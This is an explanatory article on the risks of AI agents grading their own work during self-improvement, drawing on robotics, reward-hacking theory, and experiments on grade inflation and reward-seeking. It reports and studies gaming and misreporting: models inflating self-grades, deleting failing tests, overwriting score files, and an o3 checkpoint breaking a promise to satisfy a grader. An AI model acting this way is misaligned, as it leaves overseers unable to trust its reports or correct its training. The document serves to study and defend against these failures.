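# The Risks of Agents Grading Their Own Success During Self-Improvement

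## How a self-grading loop works and where it can go wrong

A self-grading loop is a training procedure in which a learning system helps decide whether its own attempts succeeded, and then learns from those decisions. The system may be a robot that reads its own sensors to tell whether it picked something up, a language model that scores its own answers, or a coding agent that writes the tests for its own program. A wrong grade distorts reports of progress, as it would in ordinary evaluation, but it also becomes training data, so it affects the system's next attempts and, in some designs, its next grades.

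### The four steps

The loop begins when the policy, the part of the system that chooses actions or writes answers, makes one complete attempt at a task, called a rollout. A grader then gives the rollout a success label or a score. The training process uses that label either to select which rollouts to keep or as a reward, then updates the policy, and the next round starts from the updated version. If the agent produces the label, or can influence the grader that does, the label is self-assigned.

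A robot learning to pick up mugs might grip one by the rim, lift it, and drop it two seconds later. If its grader checks the gap between the fingers only at the moment of lifting, it finds them apart, takes this as a sign that the robot is holding the mug, and records a success. Training then treats the attempt as a good example and makes rim grips more likely. In the next round, the robot grips more mugs by the rim, drops more of them, and has more failures recorded as successes.

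Real robots have used graders much like this one. Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, ran between 6 and 14 robot arms for two months and collected about 800,000 grasp attempts without human labels. A grasp counted as successful if the gripper was still more than 1 cm open after closing, since something had to be holding the fingers apart. That test often missed thin objects, so the team added a second one, in which the robot photographed the bin before and after dropping whatever it held and compared the images. *Learning Gentle Grasping Using Vision, Sound, and Touch* (2025) describes a rule that the object must stay in the fingers for four seconds. Such a rule would count a grasp as successful even if the mug fell after five seconds.

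The designer wants the mug robot to keep the mug in its hand. That is the intended reward, but the training process receives only a proxy reward, in this case the finger gap. A dropped mug that the grader marks as a success is a false positive. A ruler that the robot lifted, but that is too thin to pass the 1 cm test, is a false negative. Suppose the robot makes 100 attempts, holds the object in 40 and drops it in 60, and the grader passes 36 of the good grasps and 12 of the drops. The robot then learns from 48 attempts marked as successes, a quarter of which were drops.

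The damage from a wrong label depends on how the update uses the label. Reinforcement learning treats it as a number to maximise, making the actions in high-reward rollouts more likely and those in low-reward rollouts less likely. Fine-tuning on selected rollouts discards the rollouts labelled as failures and trains the policy to imitate the rest. False positives harm both methods. A false negative removes a good example from the fine-tuning data, but in reinforcement learning it can push the policy away from behaviour that works.

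Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, give the selection step a compact form. Let p(c | x) be the probability that the policy writes program c for task x, and r(x, c) the probability that the grader accepts it. The policy then trains on the distribution

q(c | x) = p(c | x) · r(x, c) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the overall acceptance rate for the task. Real correctness appears nowhere in this expression. It affects training only to the extent that r follows it. And if r takes the same value for everything the policy is likely to write, it cancels out and q equals p. The loop still has a grading step at that point, but the step filters nothing, and the policy is simply imitating itself.

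### Why people build such loops

Agents usually grade themselves because human grading is slow and expensive. At ten seconds a label, a person would need more than 2,200 hours to grade 800,000 grasps. In the robot experiments of Levine and colleagues, people only changed the objects in the bins and switched the system on. For language models, the labels often have to come from experts. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) note that expert annotation is expensive and scarce. They add that as a model approaches or passes human level in some domain, human feedback may no longer carry enough information to improve it.

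Both are arguments for automatic grading, a broader category than self-grading. Yang and colleagues count a loop as self-improvement when it runs without continuous human labelling, even if a separate verifier assigns the grades. A verifier is a grader that runs automatically, such as a test suite or a proof checker. The pressure to use self-assigned labels is greatest where no verifier exists. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) deals with a case where a model writes its own training tasks and their scoring rubrics, so there is no reference answer to check the reward against.

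### Where the idea comes from

Machine-learning models were training on labels they had assigned themselves well before language-model agents existed. In self-training, a classifier learns from a small labelled set, predicts labels for unlabelled examples, and then trains on those predictions, known as pseudo-labels. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed that an image classifier trained naively in this way overfits to its own wrong labels. They also found that blending training examples and keeping a minimum number of truly labelled images in every training batch reduced this confirmation bias enough for pseudo-labelling to reach the best results of its time on several image benchmarks.

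A robot can grade its own attempts by acting on the world and measuring the result. In Pinto and Gupta's *Supersizing Self-supervision* (2015), a robot learned to grasp by trial and error, with the most recently trained model collecting the next batch of data. Levine and colleagues did the same on a larger scale. About half of their attempts were random, and the rest used the latest network, which they updated four times. The success rate during collection rose from 10–20% to around 70%. In a test on unfamiliar objects, the trained system failed on 20 of 100 grasps, compared with 35 for a hand-engineered system and 69 for random motion. An imperfect home-made grader can therefore be good enough to learn from, at least when the grades depend mostly on physical contact.

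With language models, grading moved closer to the model being trained. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, traces the development from STaR, which trains a model on its own written reasoning, through the larger-scale ReST-EM and the self-play method SPIN to Self-Rewarding Language Models. STaR kept reasoning that led to a known correct answer, so the grade still came from outside the model. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, the same model writes and judges the responses, so the policy and the reward change together. The survey calls this the first widely noted example of a genuinely recursive training loop and the origin of the characteristic failure of such loops.

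### Three ways the grade goes wrong

*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), an engineering guide, says the usual symptom of letting a model grade its own output is that its scores rise but the output doesn't improve. The guide classifies this as reward hacking. However, at least three separate mechanisms can produce the same pattern, and fixing one may not fix the others.

**Label drift** is a change in the grader's error rates during training, and it can happen without any pressure from the agent. Levine and colleagues' grippers wore down unevenly over months of data collection. If a worn finger no longer closed fully, an empty gripper would begin to pass the 1 cm test. A grader that worked well on old objects can also make more errors on new ones. The grader itself may change because it shares weights with the policy or because its designers update it. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026),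 in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, warn that graders may become more permissive without any gain in capability. Better performance does not rule this out. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) cites an experiment in which the agent's skills improved, but this did not establish that its evolving metric was valid.

Song and colleagues repeatedly trained SantaCoder, a small code model, on programs that it had written and then filtered by its own perplexity, a measure of how low a probability the model assigns to a piece of text. Between the first and fifth rounds, the share of programs passing the filter rose from 16.7% to 23.5%, while the model's score on MBPP+, a set of basic Python problems, fell from 14.3% to 3.2%. These results suggest that the filter's false-positive rate grew, but they don't establish it, because the pass rate and the score come from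 different sets of problems. The filter also did not cause the whole decline, since the score fell from 17.2% to 1.9% without any filter.

**Self-confirmation** happens when a model trains on its own verdicts and grows more confident in what it already believes, whether right or wrong. A model that misremembers the capital of Australia as Sydney will answer "Sydney", grade the answer against the same memory, mark it correct and train on it. This can happen without the grader changing or the policy learning to exploit it. The answer and the grade are wrong for the same reason, so their agreement is not evidence that the answer is correct.

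*False Frontiers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured self-confirmation in a loop where a proposer writes questions and answers from source documents and a solver learns to answer the questions by searching. The proposer's reward depends on how many of five solver answers match its own. After training, an outside model, GPT-6 Astra, built reference answers from the documents and counted the saved examples in which the proposer and solver had agreed on the same wrong answer. Between the first and third rounds, the share of these cases rose from 0.4% to 6.1% for the smaller of two models and from 0.3% to 8.8% for the larger, while the reward inside the loop also rose. GPT-6 Astra can make mistakes too, but its judgements were never used in training. Average scores on seven search benchmarks still rose slightly, from 38.4% to 40.0% for the smaller model and from 40.9% to 42.8% for the larger,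 so self-confirmation can build up even while a loop is improving overall.

**Exploitation of the grader** happens when training produces behaviour that scores well because of a gap in the grader. The grasping robot might learn to press its fingers against the wall of the bin, which keeps them 1 cm apart and so passes the test. The test has not changed and may be accurate on ordinary grasps, but the policy now behaves in a way that the test misjudges. This is called reward hacking, where the proxy reward goes up and the intended reward does not. When the agent controls the measurement itself, for example by overwriting the file that records its score, it is usually called wireheading.

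*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) credits Skalse and colleagues (2022) with the first formal definition, under which a proxy is unhackable only if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Few practical graders could meet that standard. The same paper cites Pan and colleagues' (2022) finding that more capable agents exploit flawed proxies more effectively, with true reward dropping sharply past a certain level of capability, so a grader that is safe with one policy may not be safe with a more capable one. Flaws are also easy to find through deliberate search. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, an adversary that attacks each rubric before the solver trains on it found 12,147 exploits across medical, legal, financial and scientific tasks. An ordinary policy, which isn't searching for exploits, would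 probably find fewer.

### How much control the agent has over its grade

Graders differ in how far the agent can move them, and this gives a rough ranking of how much suspicion a self-assigned label deserves.

An agent has the least control over its grade when the grader is a fixed outside program, such as a compiler, proof checker or hidden test suite. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction between deterministic, executable metrics and measurement by a judge. The agent can influence such a program only through the work it submits, and the acceptance rule stays just as strict as the policy gets worse. However, the grade may still not be accurate. When Song and colleagues trained the code model Qwen2.5-Coder for five rounds on programs that had to compile, 89.8% of the accepted programs in the last round ran acceptably, compared with 32.0% under the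 model's own grading. Yet the model's MBPP+ score fell from 58.2% to 12.7%, because a program can compile and do the wrong thing. On another benchmark, HumanEval+, the self-graded version finished slightly ahead of the compiler-graded one, at 12.2% against 9.8%.

An agent has more control over its grade when the grade comes from its own judgement or a vote among its own answers. It cannot edit the grade directly, but every update to the policy can also change the grader. Using a second model does not necessarily help. Chen and colleagues compared separate grading models with different training data on identical questions. When the grader had learned from the same source documents as the questions, false agreement was 6.4% and 8.7% for the two model sizes, about as bad as having no separate grader. It fell to 0.4% and 0.1% when those documents were excluded. Some robot graders that look like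 fixed tests also belong closer to this level. In *Learning Gentle Grasping Using Vision, Sound, and Touch*, a small statistical model applied the four-second rule, and during collection the team kept refitting that model on all the data available. They also corrected some labels by hand.

An agent has the most control over its grade when it writes the tests and can edit them, because it then sets the standard as well as doing the work. A coding agent with a faulty date parser can write tests only for the dates that the parser already handles. It can do this without breaking any rule, and may do it unintentionally, since it is likely to overlook in the tests whatever it overlooked in the program. If it can also change the tests after seeing the results, deleting the one that fails is often less work than fixing the bug. Pu and colleagues cite evidence that self-written tests can reward behaviour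 that later fails in deployment.

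## Deciding whether an agent's own grade may set its reward

In the simplest self-grading design, a language model writes an answer with a score between 0 and 1 underneath it, and receives that score as its reward. In a more cautious design, the model still writes the score, but the score doesn't affect training and the reward comes from another source. The choice between these designs matters most when the model can raise its score without improving its answer.

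Researchers worked out much of the theory before language-model agents existed. It deals with agents that plan perfectly, so a builder can use it to work out which behaviour the reward favours, but not whether a particular training run will produce that behaviour.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) imagines an agent that can alter its own inputs through a "delusion box" between it and the world. At each step the agent sends an action to the world and a short program to the box, which runs the program on whatever the world sends back. The program initially passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can rewrite it to output a reward of 1 forever.

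Ring and Orseau compared four agents that plan in the same way but value different things. Each can use a "delusion box" to alter its own observations. The reinforcement-learning agent uses the box to give itself constant reward. The goal-seeking agent, whose goal is defined by what it observes, fabricates the observations that count as reaching it. The agent that values correct predictions feeds itself a sequence regular enough to predict without error. Only the agent that values learning about its environment avoids relying on the box, because it would learn nothing about the world from fabricated inputs.

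The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), since in the best case there is no box and honest work earns full reward. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

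P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

The threshold is about 56% if honest work earns 0.2 and about 91% if it earns 0.9, so an agent that already does well may need stronger evidence before it switches.

The argument assumes an agent with unlimited computing power that has already explored enough for P to be as high as necessary. Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent finds the box, and show only what it would do afterward. They present their results as "statements" with supporting "arguments" rather than as theorems with full proofs.

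### The corrupted reward channel

An agent built to pursue the intended reward might seem safer, since it could treat the reward it receives as evidence and discount it where it looks wrong. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, examined whether this works. In their model, each state s of the world has a true reward Ṙ(s), but the agent observes

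R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)),

where C_s is a corruption function that can differ from state to state. One of their examples is a household robot whose reward sensor shorts out whenever it stands in the shower, and then gives the maximum reading. The true reward there is low, and the observed reward is 1.

An agent's failure can be measured by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the world from the start. If the observed reward can be corrupted in any way, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with another in which good and bad states are swapped but corruption makes the observed rewards the same. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, so any true reward it gains in one is lost in the other.

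Everitt and colleagues then made the problem easier by limiting the number of corrupt states, letting the agent move freely, and making high rewards common. Even so, they constructed a set of worlds in which an agent pursuing the true reward can lose almost as much as possible. With ten states that might be corrupt, its long-run regret is 0.9 per step out of a possible 1. This is a worst case, and many real problems will be easier. But the cause is also present in self-grading. The agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so it has no other evidence to show when that reward is too high.

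The remedy is to let the agent learn about a state from other states, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback. If at most q states give corrupt reports, the agent can learn the true reward of every state as long as it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. With q = 2, five states are enough, because at least three of them must report correctly. Asking a model to grade the same answer five times doesn't provide five such reports, since a single misconception can corrupt all five grades. An occasional careful evaluation by a person comes closer to what the theorem requires, if the agent can't influence it.

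### Why awarding oneself full marks is optimal

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) applies this argument to models that write their own grades. Its dominance lemma holds when some manipulating action is available in every state and always produces an expected reward of 1, while every honest action produces at most r_task, an amount below 1.

The proof starts with an agent that manipulates at every step. It receives the highest possible reward each time, so no other plan can be worth more. An agent that takes one honest action first loses at least 1 − r_task immediately, and it can't make up the loss because its later rewards can at best equal the maximum.

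Suppose an agent earns at most 0.2 per step for honest work, and the discount factor is 0.9, so each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. If the agent awards itself 1 at every step, its discounted total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If it does one step of honest work first, its total is at most 0.2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2. If it works honestly at every step, its total is at most 2.

The agent loses the same 0.8 by grading itself honestly for one step, whatever the discount factor, so making it more short-sighted doesn't help. An easier task reduces the loss. A model that honestly earns 0.99 gives up as little as 0.01 by grading itself accurately, although manipulation is still optimal.

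In a self-grading model, each action consists of an answer and a grade, and only the grade affects the reward. A good answer graded 1 and a nonsensical answer graded 1 earn the same reward. The lemma therefore predicts inflated grades but not worse answers.

### What happened when models graded themselves

Africa and Ting tested the prediction on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, solved single-digit arithmetic problems, and summarised news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. The external score for summaries was ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary.

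The team trained the models under three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | External score |
| Honest | Yes | External score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them should come from the link between grade and reward. The name "Honest" is slightly misleading, because the grade had no effect on training in that condition, so accurate grading wasn't rewarded.

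On summarisation, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its external score stayed around 0.05. In the Control condition, where the external score was the reward, that score reached about 0.20. Grade inflation, which Africa and Ting defined as the average self-grade minus the average external score, was about 0.92 on summarisation and 0.20 on sentiment in the Selfgrade condition.

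Inflation on summarisation was still about 0.55 in the Honest condition, where the grade did not affect reward, although it was near zero or negative on the other two tasks. Roughly 0.37 of the 0.92 inflation on summarisation therefore appeared only when the grade set the reward.

The 0.55 is hard to interpret because ROUGE can give a low score to a good summary that uses different words from the reference. Some of the apparent overconfidence may therefore come from the model grading by different criteria from ROUGE. This explanation works less well for the difference between 0.20 and 0.05, since both are ROUGE scores. Self-reward seems to have left Llama worse at the task than external reward did.

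Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while still inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that more capable models may treat task success and grade inflation as additive sources of reward. The experiment's design offers little support for this, because a correct answer earned no reward unless it also led to a higher grade. Mistral may already have been able to do single-digit sums before training, and nothing in training made it stop answering them correctly.

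The experiment is strong evidence that rewarding a model based on its own grades can inflate them. It is weaker evidence about how larger agents would behave, because both models were small and could manipulate the reward only by writing a higher number. Africa and Ting acknowledge that larger models might not exploit this setup, or might exploit it more subtly.

### Whether training will find the manipulation

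Training may not discover manipulation even when it is optimal, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the policy produces. If a policy has a 1 in 100 chance of manipulating its grade on each rollout, the chance that it never does so in 500 rollouts is less than 1%. If the chance per rollout is 1 in 10,000, that figure rises to about 95%.

Writing a top grade takes almost no exploration. Training can also raise the grade a little at a time, because a grade of 0.8 earns more reward than 0.7. Overwriting a score file is much harder to discover by chance. If an agent must take four unusual steps in a row, each with a 1 in 10 chance, it will succeed about once in 10,000 rollouts. A clean pilot is therefore weak evidence about a much longer run. A pilot of 500 rollouts would probably contain no successes, but a run of a million would contain about 100 even if training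 never made the behaviour more common.

Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguity also matters, because honest work on an ambiguous task has a lower expected reward, which makes the certain reward from a high grade attractive earlier in training. This is plausible, but the gap between inflation of 0.92 on summarisation and 0.20 on sentiment doesn't establish it, because inflation can't exceed 1 minus the external score. A model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can show at most 0.20 inflation, even if it gives itself full marks every time. Comparing how quickly the grades rose on each task would be a better test.

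How generously a model grades itself before training affects how far its grades have to rise to reach full marks. If the external score on summarisation was also near 0.20 in the Honest condition, then inflation of 0.55 implies an average self-grade of about 0.75, which is already most of the way there. A model that grades itself harshly would take longer to reach full marks, but the reward would push its grades in the same direction.

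Once a model gives itself top marks on almost everything, it may also stop learning the task. Africa and Ting's training method compares each reward with a running average of recent rewards. When nearly every rollout earns close to 1, each reward barely differs from that average and gives the model little to learn from.

### Whether training teaches models to care about the grader

The theory assumes an agent that aims at reward. A trained model might instead just repeat habits that were rewarded in training. For example, a coding model could learn to skip difficult tests without representing the grader. That would be reward hacking, but the habit might not carry over to a new way of cheating.

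*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies a broader tendency, reward-seeking, defined as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions act identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

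The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of synthetic documents describing a grader that prefers some coding style f and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, that prefers the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. They then compared how often each copy used the style:

grader gap = R(grader prefers f, other prefers not-f) − R(grader prefers not-f, other prefers f),

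where R is the share of rollouts that use f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The documents had to set the two authorities against each other because a model that learns only the grader's preference may infer that users share it.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, and averaged the results over 14 coding evaluations. The gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, while gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping promises, but smaller and less certain on two of the other main evaluations.

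In the promise task, which had higher stakes than coding style, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its work only by breaking the promise. When the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. With the preferences reversed, it did so 9% of the time. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it had read any of the documents, so its new belief about the grader mainly changed its behaviour when the grader rewarded honesty.

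Training on reward hacking also increased the gap. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models to cheat on coding tests by modifying the test files. On one coding-style measure, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for a model based on gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for one based on Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the exploits the models had learned, which suggests that at least the first model had picked up a general tendency to satisfy the grader.

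These results come from a single production training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the fine-tuning may have changed more than the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues also studied external graders and did not let the models set their own rewards, so it is an inference that a reward-seeking model would exploit a self-grade more readily. The inference is reasonable because such a model already adjusts its behaviour to what it believes will be rewarded.

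Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training models on human ratings and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a much broader warning at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Part of his argument was that training rewards high scores rather than real help, and that models are learning to game the grading. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano also said models already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator wants.

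The o3 results support this warning's claims about grading. They don't establish the takeover forecast, which also depends on the pace of progress, security and what developers do. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published the following week, Patel (2026) summarised his view that better graders and fixes for reward hacks will help for the next few generations of models. Christiano doubted that any single current approach had a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

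Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, was sympathetic to Christiano's argument and urged readers to hear all of it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, noted that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people shared his view that labs should pause work on their training algorithms.

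Two AI researchers, Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, later disagreed about how reassuring it is that current AIs mostly seem nice, though their debate was not a direct reply (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Good behaviour is less reassuring if it depends on what a model thinks its grader wants, as it did for the late o3 checkpoint. However, that checkpoint had received no safety training, so it can't settle the question for released models.

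### Choosing between reward and log

A useful test is whether the policy could get a higher grade for the same answer. If it could do so just by writing a different number, the grade should not set the reward. The lemma applies directly to this case, and Africa and Ting's models inflated their grades within just 500 rounds.

Compilers and gripper sensors usually meet this criterion, though the builder still needs to know their error rates. Tests that the agent can edit don't meet it, because the agent can change the result without changing the program.

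A model that judges its own answers, or votes among them, falls in between, because its judgement can shift with each update. Its grade can reasonably set the reward for a limited run if an independent check covers a random sample of rollouts and can stop the training. Suppose people check 50 rollouts in each round. If the average self-grade climbs from 0.6 to 0.8 while the checked success rate stays near 0.5, the builder should stop using the grade as the reward. With 50 rollouts, the checked success rate has a standard error of about 0.07, so the check can detect the divergence in this example but would miss a small one.

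Builders can also repeat Africa and Ting's comparison on their own task before committing. They would train one copy of the model with its grade ignored and another with its grade as the reward, then score both externally. Grade inflation in the first copy is the model's baseline overconfidence, and any extra inflation in the second comes from the reward.

If the grade fails these tests, it is safer to log it and take the reward from another source. Logged grades are still useful for finding tasks on which the model misjudges itself. But logging can leave an incentive to inflate them if people later use the grades to make decisions. Suppose checkpoint A succeeds on 60% of tasks and gives itself an average grade of 0.70, while checkpoint B succeeds on 50% and gives itself 0.85. A team that keeps the checkpoint with the higher self-grade will keep B, which selects for inflated grades even though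 the grade was never part of the reward.

A sufficiently aware model might also anticipate such decisions. Africa and Ting warn that future models could inflate grades that don't affect their reward in order to influence deployment, human trust or the choice of later training data. Their experiment didn't test this. An October 2026 report from Apollo Research, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, gives early signs of the kind of reasoning this would require, though considering future training is still far from falsifying a grade to affect it.

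Teams can remove the actual benefit of inflated grades by using an independent check to choose checkpoints, training data and releases, and using the logged grades only to study how accurately the model grades itself. A model might still inflate its grades if it wrongly predicted that they would affect those choices.

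## Measuring a verifier's errors before training on it

Even if an agent cannot change its grade, the grade can be wrong. An answer checker may reject "0.5" because the answer key lists "1/2", and a test suite may pass a program that crashes on an untested input. A builder needs to know how often a verifier makes each kind of mistake, and whether the policy can learn to trigger the mistakes that raise its reward.

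### How random errors weaken the reward

The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of wrong rollouts that the verifier accepts. The false-negative rate, FNR, is the share of correct rollouts that it rejects. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine the two in a single number,

J = 1 − FPR − FNR,

which statisticians call Youden's index. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that accepts half of all answers at random has a J of 0. J is negative if wrong answers pass more often than correct ones. This could happen if an answer key slipped by one row, so that nearly every correct answer failed and a wrong one occasionally matched.

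J measures how much of the learning signal survives random errors. GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method for language models, samples a group of rollouts for each task and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose that a fraction s of the rollouts are correct, and that the verifier gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Correct rollouts earn 1 − FNR on average and wrong ones earn FPR, so the group average is

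s(1 − FNR) + (1 − s)FPR = FPR + J·s.

Subtracting this average from each reward leaves

- for correct rollouts, (1 − FNR) − (FPR + J·s) = J(1 − s)
- for wrong rollouts, FPR − (FPR + J·s) = −J·s.

With a perfect verifier the results would be 1 − s and −s, so random errors multiply both by J.

For example, if a policy succeeds on 25% of its attempts and the verifier has 30% false positives and 10% false negatives, J is 0.6 and the mean reward is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.45. Correct answers then score 0.45 above the mean on average, compared with 0.75 under a perfect verifier, and wrong answers score 0.15 below it, compared with 0.25. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors increase, so in this case the gap between correct and wrong answers shrinks to about 52% of its size under a perfect verifier.

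Rad and colleagues turn this into an equation for how the policy changes. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, then p changes at the rate

−η · (J / σ) · p²(1 − p)².

Only J can change the sign of this expression. If J is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear, and the verifier's errors affect only how long that takes. If J is zero, the reward carries no information about correctness and the policy drifts. If J is negative, wrong answers become more common until they replace the correct ones. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with artificially flipped rewards, and its accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

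The theory predicts the same final accuracy for every positive J, but only with unlimited training and a policy that sometimes gets the answer right before training. Real training runs stop earlier. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that at J = 0.3 the models in this experiment scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

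### Why a high J is not enough

The derivation assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. Suppose the verifier in the example accepts anything written in a certain style. A wrong answer in that style always gets a reward of 1, which is 0.55 above the average. A correct answer in an ordinary style gets 0.9 on average, which is 0.45 above. Training therefore favours the style over correctness, even though J is 0.6.

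The measured error rates may not reveal this. If only 1 in 100 wrong answers uses the style at first, it accounts for one percentage point of the 30% false-positive rate. As training makes the style more common, the false-positive rate rises. Once every rollout uses it, all answers pass, whether correct or wrong, and J is 0. Rad and colleagues note that the error rates may drift during training, in which case J describes the direction of learning only at the moment it is measured.

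*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random verifier errors from systematic ones. An error is random if, among answers that are equally right or wrong, its likelihood does not depend on the question or the wording. A systematic error depends on some feature of the question or the answer, such as its format or a particular word. A policy can learn to produce or avoid such a feature, but it cannot learn to influence random errors.

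### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira and colleagues tested both kinds of error on sums of several decimal numbers, where a program can check every answer exactly. They started with an exact verifier, added one error pattern at a time, and trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps. Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2% of the problems on a single attempt, a measure called pass@1. The table gives their pass@1 on new problems after training.

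| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Half of wrong answers pass at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Half of correct answers fail at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Correct answers in a common format fail | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Answers within 10% of the true value pass | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Any answer with a certain polite opening word passes | 64.3% | 54.3% |
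| Any answer with a certain code-related word passes | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, though OLMo had not fully caught up when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers at random. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so its false-negative rate started close to 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the task.

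Systematic false positives were much more harmful. When near misses passed, the false-positive rate approached 100% by about step 50. Almost every rollout then earned the same reward, so the policy had nothing left to learn from and its accuracy plateaued. Accuracy also plateaued with the polite opening word, because the models could add it and still do the sum properly. The code-related word led to collapse, because the models learned to write something that looked like a program, followed by a made-up result, instead of doing the arithmetic.

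To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. They score each rollout with the exact verifier, subtract the group average and divide by the standard deviation, then average the results over the rollouts that contain the trigger. A negative value means answers containing the trigger tend to be worse than the rest. They then repeat the experiment with 51 three-word phrases, training one model per phrase.

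Phrases that were initially common and had a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. Those with a positive conditional advantage tended to produce a plateau, while rare phrases with a negative one faded. Two of the phrases had nearly the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14, but the first appeared in 12.8% of the initial outputs and the second in 5.9%. True reward ended at 0.02 after training on the more common phrase and 0.89 after training on the other.

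The policy did not always exploit a trigger. When the code-related word earned a reward only half the time, training went almost as well as with a clean verifier, probably because a correct answer always earned 1, twice the average reward for a wrong answer containing the word. A separate instruction-tuned model never produced the word during training, so the flaw did not affect it.

A lower initial error rate also did not guarantee a better result. In one test, the team halved the range of near misses that passed by accepting only those on one side of the true value. This lowered the initial false-positive rate but made the outcome worse, probably because the reward now pushed the model to err consistently in one direction.

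Egashira and colleagues also measured how often a trusted verifier, or oracle, had to replace the flawed one. Using the oracle on one step in ten was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but it only slowed the collapse. Using it on every second step prevented the collapse. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger, which they learned to combine with correct reasoning. The flawed verifier then passed every answer and provided no useful training signal, so the models improved only through the oracle steps.

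The team chose these errors by hand, and real verifiers are likely to have several at once. But the pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. This is strong evidence that measuring a verifier's error rates before training isn't enough to determine whether it is safe.

### What errors different verifiers make

Checkers that compare a final answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the mathematics answers that such checkers accept are correct, but they accept only 86–93% of correct mathematics answers and only 35–58% of correct answers to general science questions. An audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct. Settings also affect the error rate. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers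 that were mathematically identical to the reference.

Test suites tend to err the other way, by accepting wrong programs. On the Python benchmark MBPP, 15.3% of one group of model-written programs passed the original tests but failed a larger suite. Only about half of these turned out to be real errors on inspection, so the larger suite wasn't a perfect reference either. For 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs, a deliberate search found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. An ordinary policy that isn't searching for such patches may produce them much less often.

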